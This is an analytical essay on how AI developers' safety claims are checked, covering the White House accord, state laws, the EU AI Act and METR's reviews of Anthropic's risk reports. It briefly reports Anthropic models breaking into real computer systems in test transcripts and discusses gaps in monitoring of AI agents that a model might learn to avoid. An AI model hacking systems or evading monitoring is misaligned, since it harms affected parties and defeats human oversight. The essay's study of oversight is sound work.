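METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, ran a pilot assessment in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve what METR published, but the pilot was not designed to hold them robustly to account. A machine-written summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), indicates that a company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. If that is right, the pilot prevented adverse inference, because the public could not have counted a withdrawal against the company.

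### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company's main promises were to set up "robust internal controls", bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

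The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company must hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

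The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets a weak one. None of the deadlines requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so a company could meet every deadline with a friendly auditor, a narrow contract and a report that only its directors read.

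Better terms would not solve everything. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A financial auditor, by contrast, can rely on detailed rules about what counts as revenue.

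The accord's signatories present it as a first step, and its text says that it may make sense to turn the promises into law over time. Duball quotes a critic, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. The accord is faster than legislation, with Congress at an impasse, but it adds little as a check on a developer willing to deceive until somebody other than the developer controls the auditor's terms.

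### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model before releasing it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

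SB 53 does not require an audit, though an earlier draft would have required one every year from 2030 before legislators removed that provision. A large developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but can report that none were. The state office that receives the reports has no power under the law to inspect a model or a data center. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but the state mostly learns what developers choose to report. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they explain the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation.

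Other states went further in 2026. The Transparency Coalition describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires annual independent audits of leading developers and sets rules on what auditors can see and what must be published. In California, a new law, SB 813, has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors. Another, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting AI audits. METR would have to register if its reviews count as audits. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a law.

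### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities the strongest powers to verify a developer's claims. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through an interface or with access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so the developer does not choose them. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

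Unless the Commission chooses to use these powers, it relies on what developers say about their own tests. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also asks developers to bring in independent evaluators, but developers choose the evaluators and can do without them in some cases, such as when they search and find nobody qualified.

A deceptive developer can weigh the size of a fine against what it gains by lying. Suppose a lie saves a company €50 million by avoiding a delay. A single fine of about €1 million would not deter the company even if discovery were certain. If the company had €20 billion in revenue, it could face an EU fine of €600 million. The expected fine would then exceed the gain if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount were above about 8%. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which may matter more than the fine. Companies that sell shares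 to the public, as Anthropic plans to, can also face claims from investors over false statements about safety.

| Arrangement | Outside check | What it takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires, voluntarily | The company's choice of auditor, its standards and the scope it sets |
| California's SB 53 | None required | The company's statements, until an incident or an informer contradicts them |
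| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year | The auditor's skill, and the records the company supplies |
| EU AI Act | An evaluation if the Commission decides to hold one | The company's own tests until then |

None of these arrangements requires commitments, replay checks or attestation. An auditor can use these techniques only if the contract or the regulator gives it the access they require.

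### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A review from October 2026 shows how much an audit depends on what the auditor gets to see. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed that argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the researchers made only minor changes after its feedback.

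Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

Anthropic concedes in its public report that its monitoring of AI agents has gaps, but leaves out the details to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. This is a good reason, since a model could learn from the details how to avoid the monitoring. The internal version gave examples, which made the reviewers more worried because they came to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

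The reviewers could not confirm that the internal report was true, because they had no logs to compare it with and did not test the models for the review. Nothing suggests that Anthropic lied to them, but a review like this would probably have missed a false but consistent description of its monitoring. The review drew on secret material, but it relied on the developer's word as much as what Brundage and colleagues call a level 1 audit does.

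Evidence from outside a developer's report can change an auditor's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. If METR had relied only on the evidence in that report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

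### More access, with redactions

The terms of METR's access have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

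Anthropic soon used that right. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and its contract let it disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether its findings depended on that material. Such disclosure is valuable because readers at least know that they can't check the conclusion for themselves.

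Secrecy can mislead even when every published sentence is accurate. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither a law against false statements nor a zero-knowledge proof would easily deal with a case like this, because "not yet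 by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary.

### Company-chosen auditors, for and against

The companies' case rests partly on their need to protect trade secrets and keep safety details from criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses this by showing evaluators far more than the company could publish and letting them give the public their reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise in testing leading models and should neither own part of the company nor depend on it financially. Few organizations have that expertise, and companies understandably want to choose who sees their secrets. An auditor assigned at random, as in Gujarat, might be independent but unable to do the work.

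Inviting outsiders in can also help an honest company find its own mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company then discovered a batch the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

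In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

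METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This removes the fear of losing a fee, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do its most important work and could fear losing that. METR's three reviews have been blunt, which counts against it being a captive auditor. But in all three, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so they don't show what would happen if METR concluded that it was high.

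A company could keep its secrets without letting its managers control the auditor. Anthropic already has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board and may ask for an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not asked for one when Mowshowitz looked at the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Under a stronger arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would assign each one an auditor from a list of qualified organizations. The contract would list the permitted reasons for redaction in advance and let a second outsider check disputed redactions. If the developer ended the audit early, the auditor would be free to tell the public.
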